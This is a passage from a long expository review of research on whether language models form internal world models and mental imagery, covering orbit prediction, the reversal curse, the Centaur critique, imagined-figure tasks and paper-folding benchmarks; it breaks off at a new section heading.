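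In a third experiment, the faulty systems looked properly connected but transferred no force to the weight. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus averaged 50.8%, no better than guessing. GPT-4o alone scored 55%, but when the researchers swapped left and right, it didn't tend to succeed on the same pairs. The models' correct answers in the second experiment therefore probably came from noticing an untidy layout, not from working out how force travels along a rope. The study tested only models from 2023 and 2024, none of them trained to reason at length, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

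### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model might also learn to predict something very well without learning the law behind it. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses and could predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits by the force of gravity. Both methods predict the same orbits, but only Newton's also accounts for falling apples and tides.

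Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect. The researchers then gave it extra training on a new task, to predict the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. Newton's law gives this force as

*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

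where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A model that had been using this law to predict orbits should have needed only a few examples to learn the task.

The model's predictions were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fitted them, and got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which leaves out distance. When they applied the same search to a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time. The differing formulas show that no single sensible law was guiding the model, but they aren't evidence that it contained five laws, because the program will return some formula for almost any set of poor predictions.

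Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller version with three general language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt gave 450 positions of a planet, with the sun at the origin, and the size of the force at ten of them. The prompt labelled these numbers "outcomes" and didn't mention force. In the published example, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the outcome is 0.00002908, and at (−26.04, −7.08) when it is 0.00002909. Multiplying each outcome by the squared distance from the sun gives about 0.0212 both times, as Newton's law requires. Dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at any other position gives the outcome there. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 656.5, so the outcome should be about 0.0000323.

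Most of the models' predictions were poor, although Newton's law surely appeared many times in the training data of all three. This fits the idea that a model can have learned a law and still not apply it when the question doesn't name it. But a physics student might not recognise the numbers as forces either, and the test covered only five solar systems.

### Enough of the board

The same researchers returned to Othello, the game in which earlier probes had found a representation of the board. They trained a model that had already learned to predict legal moves to report the whole board. It often got some discs wrong, yet the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The model seemed to have recovered enough of the board to choose a legal move, but not always the whole board.

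Vafa and colleagues tested models using a corridor of squares, where a player can step left, step right or stay. In a corridor of five squares, all three moves are legal on squares 2, 3 and 4, but the player can't step left from square 1 or right from square 5. When given new tasks that depended on the player's position, the models tended to treat squares with the same legal moves more alike than squares with different ones. A person would easily tell squares 2 and 4 apart.

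These results conflict less with the earlier work than they might seem to. Even the earlier probes misread about one square per board, so a nearly complete board could easily contain an error. Training on Othello moves also helped models answer new questions about the board, such as whether black or white had more discs. A model first trained to predict moves reached 96% on this question, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. This suggests the representation supports some further inferences, even if it leaves out details that a person looking at the board would see.

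### Two models of the same orbit

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the result about orbits depends on how the model is built. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens. At the start of training, it represented neighbouring positions no more similarly than distant ones, and it never learned an accurate map of space. Without accurate distances, it couldn't have worked out a force that depends on distance.

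They replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers and added small errors to the positions during training, so that the model learned to recover from its own mistakes. They then varied how many earlier positions the model could use. Two are enough in principle, because they show how fast the planet is moving and in which direction. If the positions are a short time Δ*t* apart, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²,

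and the acceleration comes from the force.

Two models predicted orbits using different representations. In a model limited to two positions, a simple probe could read the force from the hidden states almost perfectly. A model with 100 positions carried less precise information about force, but a probe could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly. The first model resembled Newton, while the second resembled Kepler and was more accurate over long periods.

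This is a very clear example of similar answers from different representations. A small change in design switched the model from one to the other, so the difference isn't a fixed limit of this kind of model. Liu and colleagues expect the Newton-like model to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they call this speculation. A probe shows that a hidden state carries information about force, but they didn't test whether the model could use that information for anything except predicting the next position.

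### Facts that run in one direction

The best-known sign that models might store connected facts separately is the reversal curse, found in models that are now several generations old. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model named the right person 97% of the time when asked who composed the work, but almost never gave the right description when asked to describe the person. GPT-4 showed a milder version with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so they were able to make the inference.

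Training on text in both directions can remove much of the problem, as *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) reports cases where a model reversed facts it had learned in one direction, if they belonged to a larger structure of knowledge.

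But a model that passes the test may still store the two directions of a fact separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared training methods in which a model fills in blanked-out words, so that it sometimes has to predict the first name in a fact from what follows. Models trained this way could reverse facts they had seen in only one direction, succeeding 17% to 100% of the time depending on the method and the data. The success rate fell to zero when training never blanked out the first name.

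Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked at the models' hidden states. If a model had a single representation of a fact, its states for "A is the director of B" and "B was directed by A" should be closer to each other than to its states for unrelated facts. The two states weren't especially close. They also used a simple probe to look for a consistent shift from the state for each fact to the state for its reverse, and didn't find one. They conclude that the models probably stored each fact as two separate entries, though they allow that a more complicated link could exist that their probe wouldn't have detected.

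Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose that models have trouble reversing facts because they may fail to connect two representations of the same person. One forms in the lower layers when the model reads the name, and the other forms in the upper layers when it is about to produce the name. They tested this by giving each person and relation its own code instead of a name made of tokens. Ordinary models then learned to reverse facts well without special training. This suggests that the architecture can support a connected representation, but that learning from names doesn't reliably produce one.

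### Centaur and the LAPITHS critique

Binz and colleagues have made the most ambitious claim that a model works as people do. They trained the language model Llama 3.1 further on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychology experiments, and the resulting system, Centaur, was good at predicting what participants would choose. They also reported that its hidden states corresponded more closely to human brain activity after this training, and they presented Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition.

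Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that this confuses matching people's behaviour with sharing their mental processes, a mistake they call the ascription fallacy. An aeroplane's wings don't explain how a bird flaps, even though both fly. In their view, we should expect a system trained to reproduce human choices to succeed as Centaur does, whatever happens inside it. To judge claims that a system thinks as people do, their LAPITHS framework rates it on how far its structure follows what we know about the mind, how many kinds of task it can do, and how closely its performance matches people's, including errors and response times where available.

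People who hold this view ask researchers to choose a level of description and show that the model resembles people at that level. They don't ask for an exact copy of a human mind, because an exact copy would explain nothing.

Da Pelo and colleagues' main experiment used the two-step task. A participant makes a first choice that usually leads to one pair of options but occasionally to another, then picks from that pair and may win a reward. Suppose the first choice leads to the less common pair, and the participant wins a reward. Someone who repeats successful choices will make the same first choice again, while someone who plans will switch to the choice that usually leads to the rewarding pair, so the pattern of choices gives some information about how a person decides. The researchers gave language models other than Centaur a description of the task, without training them on it. These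 models fitted human choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences weren't statistically significant. Models without Centaur's special training also matched human brain scans to a similar degree.

This is a strong argument against treating Centaur's scores as evidence that it is special, but a weaker argument that its processes are unlike ours. The comparison models were also language models, so they may share whatever process Centaur uses, and their success could even mean that ordinary training on text already produces something human-like. To rule that out, researchers would need to show that a system that clearly works differently, such as a large table of past choices, does equally well on new tasks.

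The critique also concerns strong equivalence more than functional equivalence. Centaur could be functionally equivalent to people on many tasks without sharing their mental steps, if it drew the same inferences with similar difficulty and similar errors. Its predictions of choices in familiar experiments don't establish even functional equivalence, because those experiments test only a small part of what people can do with what they know.

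### How connected human knowledge is

Defenders of the models can reply that people's knowledge is patchy too. Many people can define the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something only because of what it has already cost) and still sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. Mancoridis and colleagues accept part of this point. They note that a student who can state the quadratic formula may still not understand it, so we need to see the student apply it a few times. They therefore counted only models that had defined a concept and also classified several examples correctly. Performance on further examples improved only modestly, so the stricter test doesn't seem to remove the problem.

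People also have trouble with imagined shapes and machines. In the study by Finke and colleagues, most of the students who correctly built the pine tree from an imagined H didn't recognise it. Robertson and Wolff cite research in which people's success with pulley diagrams depended heavily on whether they attended to the relevant parts. It would be unfair to expect a model to have complete, connected knowledge of a subject when most people don't.

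These comparisons don't show that the gaps are the same. The student who fails to see the tree hasn't contradicted anything, whereas GPT-4o rejected about a third of its own examples. A fair test would give the same items to people who can define the concepts, then compare the number and pattern of their mistakes with the model's.

The other reply is that some gaps close when a model can reason before answering. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that a version of Claude with reasoning did significantly better than one without it on altered stories about what people think. Two of the alterations remained hard for current models, possibly because they are easy only for someone who can picture the scene.

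Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts and then trained it to reason about what it had learned. It became much better at combining facts. For example, such a model can conclude that dogs are warm-blooded after learning that dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded. The researchers used invented names so that the model couldn't already know the answers. On some of these problems it did about as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt, and it also improved on a separate set of facts.

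Pure reversals remained difficult. Asked who had swum with the Kraken, the model never went directly from the description to the name, but went through the invented celebrities one at a time, retrieving a description of each, such as an architect or a hoverboard racer, until one matched. This method fails if the right name doesn't come up or if the model gets a description wrong, and the model still did much worse than one with the facts in its prompt.

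People sometimes do the same. To find the letter two places before H, many of us run through part of the alphabet in order. We would still say that someone who does this has a representation of the alphabet, but one that is easier to use forwards.

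## Whether imagining a shape requires an inner picture

Mental imagery is forming and changing a perception-like representation of something that isn't present to the senses, as people do when they rotate a letter in their heads. Most people say they do this by picturing the letter. Some psychologists think this is roughly right, because the representation has a pictorial format. Others think the representation is a description and only seems like a picture.

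Language models offer a new way to test whether imagery tasks require a pictorial format. If the tasks do require one, a system that works in words should fail them. If it succeeds, either the tasks don't need a picture or the system has something like one.

### Kosslyn and Pylyshyn

The dispute began in the 1970s. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn was the main defender of the view that imagining involves inner pictures, and Pylyshyn was its best-known critic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pylyshyn proposed that mental images are more like descriptions and have no spatial layout of their own.

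Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) set out a pictorial theory and the evidence for it. In one well-known kind of experiment, people memorised a map, imagined it, and moved their attention from one landmark to another. They took longer when the landmarks were further apart, as they would with a real map. Kosslyn took this as a sign that the image itself has something like distance.

Pylyshyn replied that people know from experience how long it takes to look across a map, so when asked to scan an imagined one, they try to do what they would do if they were looking at it, including the delay. In one experiment that favours this reply, people took longer to scan a stretch of an imagined map marked as 80 miles than one marked as 20 miles, although the two were equally long on the map. A defender of inner pictures could answer that people scanned more slowly when they believed the distance was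 greater, but then scanning times depend on beliefs as well as on the layout of an image.

Pylyshyn also objected that an inner picture explains very little if it needs an inner viewer who can already recognise things. Kosslyn's side answered that the brain processes the picture in further stages, and pointed to a computer program that modelled the theory. The program drew crude pictures out of typed characters and moved them on a screen. Kosslyn and his colleague Steven Shwartz hoped to add a part that could recognise these pictures, but they never did, so the person at the screen still had to do it.

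The program does show that a pictorial format needn't be a literal picture, because its images began as files in a digital computer. A language model could in principle keep something similar in its hidden states, so the idea that it works only in words, though natural, is an assumption.

McCarty and Morales describe it as largely settled that most people imagine shapes with inner pictures, while the Encyclopedia describes the question as unresolved. In the same dispute, Anderson argued that pictures and language-like descriptions can produce the same behaviour, given suitable processes for using them.

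### A D, a J and an umbrella

People who look at the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit can usually find both animals. In 1985, Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg showed people ambiguous drawings of this kind, took the drawings away, and asked them to find the other reading in their mental image. Nobody could, although they could find it after drawing the figure from memory and looking at what they had drawn. Chambers and Reisberg concluded that a mental image, unlike a picture, includes an interpretation.

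Finke and colleagues replied with experiments in which people had to discover something new in a mental image. In the first, 12 students imagined pairs of figures combined, such as an X on top of an H, and reported any new shapes they noticed. Together, the X and H contain an M, several triangles and something like a butterfly. Over six pairs of figures, the students reported 120 new geometric shapes and 39 new letters, numbers or objects.

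The umbrella comes from a later experiment, the one with the pine tree. The students imagined a capital D, turned it a quarter turn to the left, and placed a capital J at the bottom. The result can also be worked out in words:

1. A D has a straight stroke on the left and a curve that bulges to the right.
2. A quarter turn to the left takes the left side to the bottom and the right side to the top, so the D becomes a dome with a flat base.
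3. A J is an upright with a hook at its foot. Placed under the dome, it looks like a stick with a bent end.
4. An object with a dome on top and a hooked stick below it is probably an umbrella.

The students had to guess the object after every step, so the researchers could check whether students could predict it from the first instructions. Nobody named the umbrella before adding the J. Of the 11 students who made the changes correctly, 10 then named it. But nobody recognised a yield sign made from an upside-down T and a triangle, or a clock face made from part of a k inside a circle. Across all six figures, students who made the changes correctly named the object 48% of the time.

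Finke and colleagues concluded that a mental image contains enough geometry for people to decide afterwards what it shows. This is a good argument against the idea that images are only interpretations. It is a weaker argument that images are pictures, because a list of coordinates or a careful description also contains geometry. McCarty and Morales say researchers have argued that the task can be solved only with a pictorial representation, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

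Slezak (1991), in *Can Images Be Rotated and Inspected?*, objected that the task was too unlike the duck and the rabbit. A D on its side doesn't look like another object, so people have no strong interpretation to give up. Slezak used drawings that show one animal upright and another after a quarter turn, such as a duckling that becomes a rabbit. People looked at each drawing for ten seconds, then imagined it turned and tried to find something else in it. They succeeded with 35% of the drawings, and nobody succeeded with the first one, when they didn't yet know there might be a second animal. Many answered that the turned duckling was a duckling on its back.

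The first drawing was everyone's first attempt at the task, and Slezak accepts that practice could explain some of the later improvement. But people who could see the drawing noticed the rabbit as soon as it turned, so the difference between seeing and imagining was large. Both sets of results make sense if mental images contain geometric information but people find it hard to ignore what they already take an image to show.

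### Sixty imagined figures

To compare people with language models, McCarty and Morales used 60 sets of instructions, each with two to four steps. They adapted 12 from Finke and colleagues and wrote 48 new ones so that models couldn't have memorised the answers. In one new set, two lowercase o's go side by side and touching, with a third o on top in the middle and a v underneath, which could make an ice cream, some balloons or a bunch of flowers. In another, two capital B's, one of them mirrored, form a butterfly, with a v on top for the antennae. A ladder was among the easiest, and a computer mouse made from an S, a C, a line and a D was among the hardest.

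The 100 human participants, recruited online, each received 15 of the 60 sets. They listened to recordings because a printed letter might have influenced the shape they imagined. The speaker identified letters with phrases such as "B, as in Bravo". Participants could replay the recordings but were told not to draw. The models received the same instructions in writing.

Since many figures have more than one reasonable answer, McCarty and Morales made a picture of each result and recruited 376 other people to rate how well it represented each answer, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). The researchers also rated every answer themselves, and the final score was the average of their rating and the other people's.

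| Participant | Average score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, drawing each step | 2.77 |
| o4-mini | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.12 |
| Qwen 3 VL | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

GPT-5's average rose with the number of reasoning tokens, from 2.04 with the minimum to 2.53 with a low amount, 2.97 with a medium amount and 3.35 with the most. Seeing earlier sets of instructions in the same conversation made no clear difference to how o3 performed, so o3 doesn't seem to have learned the task from practice.

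Drawing the figure didn't help the models. In one version of the test, o3 used an image generator to draw it and then changed the drawing at each step. Its average fell from 3.13 to 2.77. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as badly with drawings as without them.

### Three explanations

McCarty and Morales consider three explanations for the models' success. A model trained only on text might solve the task with descriptions, since it has never received anything else. A model also trained on images might still use descriptions, but with facts about appearance that nobody had written down. Or a model might form something like a picture and change it step by step.

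They think the pictorial explanation is the least likely because it would require a model to combine shapes accurately in an internal image, and image generators often make mistakes when they combine things. They also cite research by Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues, who found that pictorial information from an input image disappears early in the language part of a model. Models also do better with extra reasoning tokens, which suggests that they rely heavily on language for the task.

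None of this rules out a pictorial format. A model needs far less detail to solve the umbrella item than to paint an umbrella, and a coarse grid like the one for H might be enough. Reasoning tokens are text, but text can contain a grid of characters or a list of coordinates. Researchers could look for such a layout in the hidden states and then disturb it, as was done with the Othello board, but McCarty and Morales tested only the models' answers.

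The study also gives no clear example of a model succeeding after training on text alone. The models that did better than people can all take images as input. Three of the four openly available models, Qwen 3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, work only with text, and all three scored below people. Qwen 3 VL, which takes images, scored 0.41 points higher than Qwen 3, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The companies' models may also be better for reasons unrelated to images, such as size or training in reasoning. So the results suggest that a model can solve the task without drawing anything, but not that it could have learned to do so without training on images.

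### How strong the result is

Gemini 3 Pro's lead over people is large enough that small changes in scoring probably wouldn't remove it. The result for o3 is less certain. Its average was 0.28 points above people's (*p* = .0067), a gap that would be rare if there were no real difference. But McCarty and Morales made 18 comparisons with people, so they set a stricter threshold of 0.05/18, or about .0028. By that standard o3 did not clearly beat people, although they count it among the models that did. GPT-5, o3-Pro and Gemini 3 Pro all met the threshold.

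McCarty and Morales's own ratings make up half of every score. They gave their ratings this much weight because the outside raters gave high marks to answers that only repeated the instructions, such as "bd" for a b pressed against a d. But McCarty and Morales knew what each figure was supposed to be, and they gave the top mark more often than the outside raters did. This could favour whoever tends to give the expected answer, even if an unexpected one fits the picture just as well. They have published both sets of ratings, so other researchers can check how much this weighting affects the results.

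People also said some version of "I don't know" 54 times in 1,500 answers, while the models never did. The researchers didn't collect ratings for these non-answers. If the human average leaves them out, counting each as a 1 would lower it from 2.85 to about 2.78 and slightly increase the models' lead. But for some purposes, admitting uncertainty is better than giving a confident wrong answer, and the score doesn't reflect this.

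A model might also guess an object from the letters without working out their arrangement. Finke and colleagues guarded against this by asking for a guess at every step, but McCarty and Morales asked only for the final object. McCarty and Morales argue that their new figures are too unusual for guessing to explain the scores, which seems right for most of the figures. Changing one instruction would be a simple further check. If the D turns to the right instead of the left, it becomes a bowl, and adding the J makes the figure look more like a wine glass with a bent stem than an umbrella. A model that still answered "umbrella" would be guessing from the letters.

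*Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large Language Models* (McCarty and Morales, 2026), a later conference abstract, reported that people and models made very different mistakes on a large proportion of the figures. This difference matters for functional equivalence, but it doesn't show up in the averages. Different models tended to give the same answers, while people's answers varied more and individual people's answers often scored higher than the models'. Both people and models sometimes misunderstood the intermediate steps, though in somewhat different ways. For example, a balloon with a string and a bow can look like a stick person if the proportions are wrong.

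The best models make the same kind of inference as people, and do so more successfully on average, but the pattern of errors suggests that they reach their answers differently. The errors don't show whether the models use a description or a picture, because either one, with the wrong proportions, could lead a model to mistake a balloon for a person.

### People who report no pictures

Between 1% and 4% of people have aphantasia, and their accuracy on mental rotation already suggests that imagery tasks don't require a conscious picture.

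One of McCarty and Morales's 100 participants got the lowest possible score on a questionnaire about the vividness of mental images, which suggests aphantasia, the absence of such images. That person ranked fifth on the imagined figures. Of the seven who reported extremely vivid images, three finished in the top quarter and the other four ranked between 77th and 94th. Across the whole group, people who reported more vivid imagery did slightly worse, though the relationship was weak enough to be chance. One person with aphantasia proves little, but the questionnaire did not predict who would do well.

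Lachlan Kay, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson asked people with and without aphantasia how they solve such problems. According to Nautilus' *When Logic Beats Imagination* (2024), most people with ordinary imagery reported turning the objects in their minds, while most of those with aphantasia reported using rules. For instance, to decide which hand a stick figure was using, they might reason that a figure seen from behind has its right hand on the viewer's right. The group with aphantasia also gave fewer fast but wrong answers than the comparison group.

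This is the best evidence that people can solve some imagery tasks with something like descriptions. It isn't conclusive, because people are often wrong about how they think, and Morales and others have argued elsewhere that unconscious images are possible. The questionnaire can't settle this either, since it measures what people experience and not the format of the representation. A person could have vivid images and still solve the umbrella problem with a description.

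### Where things are and what they look like

McCarty and Morales suggest another possibility, that imagery is two abilities. Object imagery represents what things look like, including their colour and surface, while spatial imagery represents where they are relative to one another. Someone imagining their kitchen might know that the kettle is left of the sink without being able to picture the colour of the tiles.

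There is some evidence that people can have spatial abilities without conscious visual imagery. McCarty and Morales cite *Is visual imagery really visual?* (Farah, 1987) as evidence that some patients who lost conscious imagery after brain damage could still reason about space. They also cite a study by Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues, in which people drew scenes from memory. Those with aphantasia remembered fewer objects and details than others did, but placed what they remembered just as accurately.

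The umbrella task depends mostly on spatial relations. The dome has to be on top and the hook below, but the colour of the D and the thickness of its lines don't matter. A language model that represented these relations could do well without representing anything more about how an umbrella looks. Patel and Pavlick's experiments with directions and grids, which McCarty and Morales cite, suggest that even a text-only model can learn some spatial relations.

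This explanation fits people with aphantasia as well as the models, but it doesn't determine the format of spatial imagery. "The hook is below the dome" could be represented as a sentence, a pair of coordinates or two marks on an inner map. The original question is less important for this task, though, because a system can't recognise the umbrella without information about where the parts are and which objects have parts in those places, and the results so far don't show that it also needs an internal representation that looks like an umbrella.

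### Whether drawing helps a model

People often benefit from drawing what they imagine. In one experiment by Finke and colleagues, there were 18 cases in which a student made all the changes correctly but didn't recognise the result. In 15 of them, the student recognised it after drawing it. If o3 had benefited in the same way, its score should have risen when it could draw.

Two studies from 2026 help explain why it didn't. In *MENTISOCULI*, Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) created five kinds of puzzle that people naturally solve by picturing them, each at five levels of difficulty. In one, Rush Hour, a player has to free a red car from a crowded car park by moving other vehicles. The vehicles stand at odd angles, which makes the scene hard to reduce to a simple grid. Zeller and colleagues compared models that reason only in text with models that can also generate images as they reason,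 and found that drawing didn't reliably help on any of the puzzles. At the hardest level, no model did better than chance.

The researchers then replaced the models' drawings with correct ones. Gemini's scores rose sharply on a puzzle about choosing pieces to fill an outline. On two puzzles that involve folding, the correct drawings only brought its image-generating versions up to the level of the versions that reason in text. On the remaining puzzles, the models didn't reliably beat chance even with correct drawings. So the models often draw the wrong thing, and they sometimes can't use a correct drawing.

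A third test is especially relevant to the choice between pictures and descriptions. Zeller and colleagues described Rush Hour in text, giving the size of the car park, the position of the exit, and each vehicle's centre, size, angle and direction of travel. Most people would find this version tedious and want to sketch it first, but Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 solved it about as well as people solved the picture version. The comparison group was only five PhD students, two of them among the researchers, so their results are a rough guide to what skilled people can do rather than a human average.

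The picture and the numbers are an example of representations that contain the same information but aren't computationally equivalent, because the picture is easier for people to use and the numbers are easier for the models. This difference also explains why extra reasoning tokens helped GPT-5 with the imagined letters but hardly helped GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 with the pictures in Rush Hour. The letter task begins in words, so a model can start reasoning at once. In Rush Hour it first has to work out from the picture where everything is, and more reasoning won't correct a position it has misread.

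The drawings and the written answers also often didn't match. When the researchers read the moves directly from the images a model generated, they found that about half of the solved puzzles had a correct solution in only the images or only the text. A person who sketches a solution and then describes it would normally give the same moves both times.

### Training on images without drawing them

Learning to make drawings might improve a model's other representations, even if the drawings don't help when it answers a question. Bigverdi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, tested this with BAGEL, an openly available model that can read and generate images. In their path-tracing task, the model is given a plan of a room with a marked path and has to choose which of four objects someone halfway along the path would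 see on one side.

One version of the model learned to draw the view from the halfway point before answering, and another learned to describe that view in words. The researchers then tested both versions with and without that step.

| Training | Draws or describes first | Answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the view | 50.4% | 61.1% |
| Describing the view | 53.1% | 55.8% |

The model trained to draw scored much higher when it answered without drawing. It scored 86.7% when given a correct picture in place of its own, so on this task it could use a good picture but usually couldn't make one. It also scored higher than the model trained on descriptions when both answered directly. Bigverdi and colleagues suggest that learning to draw the hidden view gave the model a better internal representation of space, which it could use without drawing.

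That is plausible, but another comparison in the same study weakens it. A third version of the model, trained only on questions and correct answers, averaged 65.7% across three forms of the path-tracing task, while the version trained on drawings averaged 49.0%. Training on long descriptions may simply have made the version that used them worse, which would make the drawings look more helpful than they were.

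The model trained on drawings did better in unfamiliar surroundings than the one trained on answers alone. It scored 57.5% rather than 54.7% on path tracing in real buildings, and 87.0% rather than 82.0% on imagining a room from another position. These differences are encouraging but small, at about 9 questions out of 332 and 15 out of 300. The model trained on drawings also had the highest score on a third task, counting objects seen from several positions, but the paper's text and tables are inconsistent about whether it drew anything before answering.

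Drawings may be more useful if the model can make them precisely. In *MentalThink*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to draw in SVG, a code that specifies shapes by their coordinates. An H in SVG can be three lines with the positions of their ends, much like the coordinates that showed how the letter folds. A program turns the code into a picture, which the model then views, and it can change the code if something seems wrong. Because the program draws exactly what the code specifies, this method avoids the stray changes that image generators tend to introduce.

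Lin and colleagues compared reasoning with SVG drawings to two other methods, using the same teaching model and the same questions. On MindCube, a test of reasoning about scenes from a few views, the model scored 57.8% when it reasoned with SVG drawings, 42.5% when it reasoned in text, and 41.1% when it reasoned with boxes drawn around objects. After further training, which included questions from MindCube's own training set, the SVG model scored 76.0%.

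This is the clearest case so far of a model that benefits from drawing, but it doesn't show whether pictures help more than descriptions, because the model had both the SVG code, which is a description, and the picture it produced. To find out which of them helps, researchers would need to test the model with the code alone.

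## Whether models can fold and rotate objects as people do

Joining a D and a J into an umbrella takes one simple turn, and a rough idea of the result is enough to name it. Other tests require people to mentally turn or fold an object and then judge its exact shape. Psychologists have used such tests for more than fifty years, recording how long people take and whether they answer correctly.

### Turning takes people time

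In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of objects made of cubes. The two drawings showed either the same object from different angles or an object and its mirror image. The time people took to recognise a match rose steadily with the angle between the two views, by about a second for every 60 degrees. A year later, Shepard and Feng gave people drawings of six connected squares that fold into a cube. Two of the squares had an arrow at one edge, and people had to decide whether the arrows would meet on the finished cube. They took longer when the folds moved more squares.

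We can learn more about the process from response times than from accuracy. Suppose two systems compare turned shapes and never make a mistake. One turns a shape a few degrees at a time until it lines up with the other shape, so a turn of 120 degrees takes twice as long as a turn of 60. The other uses the formula that sends each point (*x*, *y*) to (*x* cos *θ* − *y* sin *θ*, *x* sin *θ* + *y* cos *θ*), where *θ* is the angle. It does four multiplications for each point, so it takes the same time whatever the angle. Only the first system would show the steady rise in response time with angle that Shepard and Metzler found in people.

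Pylyshyn's objection that people may copy the time a real action would take is weaker here, since participants only had to judge whether two objects matched. But *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) reports that response times varied widely at large angles, both in its own experiment and in an earlier dataset. This variation casts doubt on the idea that people mentally rotate objects at one fixed speed.

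For a language model, the signs to look for are more mistakes or more reasoning tokens on larger turns.

### A folded sheet in coordinates

In a paper-folding test, someone folds a sheet and punches a hole through it, and the solver has to work out where the holes will be when the sheet is open again. Take a sheet 4 units wide and 4 units high, with its bottom left corner at (0, 0):

1. Fold the left half over the right half, along the line *x* = 2.
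2. Fold the top half down over the bottom half, along *y* = 2. The paper now has four layers.
3. Punch a hole at (3, 1).
4. Undo the last fold. This reflects the hole across *y* = 2, sending (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, 4 − *y*), and adds a hole at (3, 3).
5. Undo the first fold. This sends (*x*, *y*) to (4 − *x*, *y*) and adds holes at (1, 1) and (1, 3).

The unfolded sheet has four holes, at the corners of a square. Each fold doubles the number of holes if the punch goes through every layer.

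Sometimes the punch misses some of the layers. Suppose the first fold brings the top right corner down to the bottom left, along the diagonal *x* + *y* = 4, which leaves a triangle. The second fold brings the left part of the triangle over the right part, along *x* = 2, and the punch goes in at (3, 2). It passes through only the two layers that came from the left, because the right part of the triangle doesn't extend to (3, 2), where 3 + 2 is more than 4. The open sheet therefore has two holes, at (1, 2) and (2, 3), rather than the four that reflecting the point across both creases would give.

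A wrong answer can reveal the solver's method. Someone who reflects every hole without checking whether there is paper underneath will get the first problem right but report four holes in the second.

### Paper folding in text, images and video

Yilmaz, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *MentalBlackboard*, gave models problems of this kind with up to four folds, or up to three folds and up to three turns of the whole sheet. The model must give the shape, size, position and direction of every hole, and a single error makes the answer wrong. The problems come as videos, series of images, or text in which a grid of symbols represents the paper.

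The best model, OpenAI's o3, solved 25% of the problems in text, 10% in images and 8% in video. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because the text version leaves out the direction of the holes. Yilmaz and colleagues therefore also compared the three formats on the same 315 problems, ignoring direction in all three.

| Model | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 25.1% | 19.0% | 15.9% |
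| Claude Opus 4.1 | 17.5% | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| Claude 4 | 12.4% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Text is still the easiest format for most of the models, though o3's advantage with text is much smaller than it first appeared.

People were given only problems with one or two steps, and they scored 75% in every format. On the same kinds of problems, o3 scored 41% in text, 22% in images and 17% in video. People gave only 16 answers per format, 12 of them correct, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The gap between people and models is therefore clear for images and video but a little less certain for text. The sample is also too small to show that people find the three formats equally easy.

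Misreading the punched hole probably doesn't explain the low scores on images. In early tests, models often got a hole's position and direction wrong, so the researchers described both in words in the prompts. In another task, o3 saw one sheet folded, punched and opened, and then a second sheet with the same folds but one property of the hole changed. It correctly described the opened second sheet about 71% of the time. A solver can do this by comparing the two cases, without working out how the paper unfolds.

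In the video problems, o3 always named the correct way to unfold a sheet with a single sideways fold. It was right for 91% of sheets with a single fold up or down, but only 6% of those with a diagonal fold. When the sheet was turned after folding, accuracy fell to 38% for sideways folds and 29% for up-or-down folds. For example, if someone folds the top half down and then turns the sheet a quarter turn anticlockwise, the flap now opens from right to left. In about 13% of all the video problems, o3 also reported extra holes where a diagonal fold had left uneven layers. We would expect this mistake from a solver that reflects holes without keeping track of the paper.

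### Turned blocks and folded cubes

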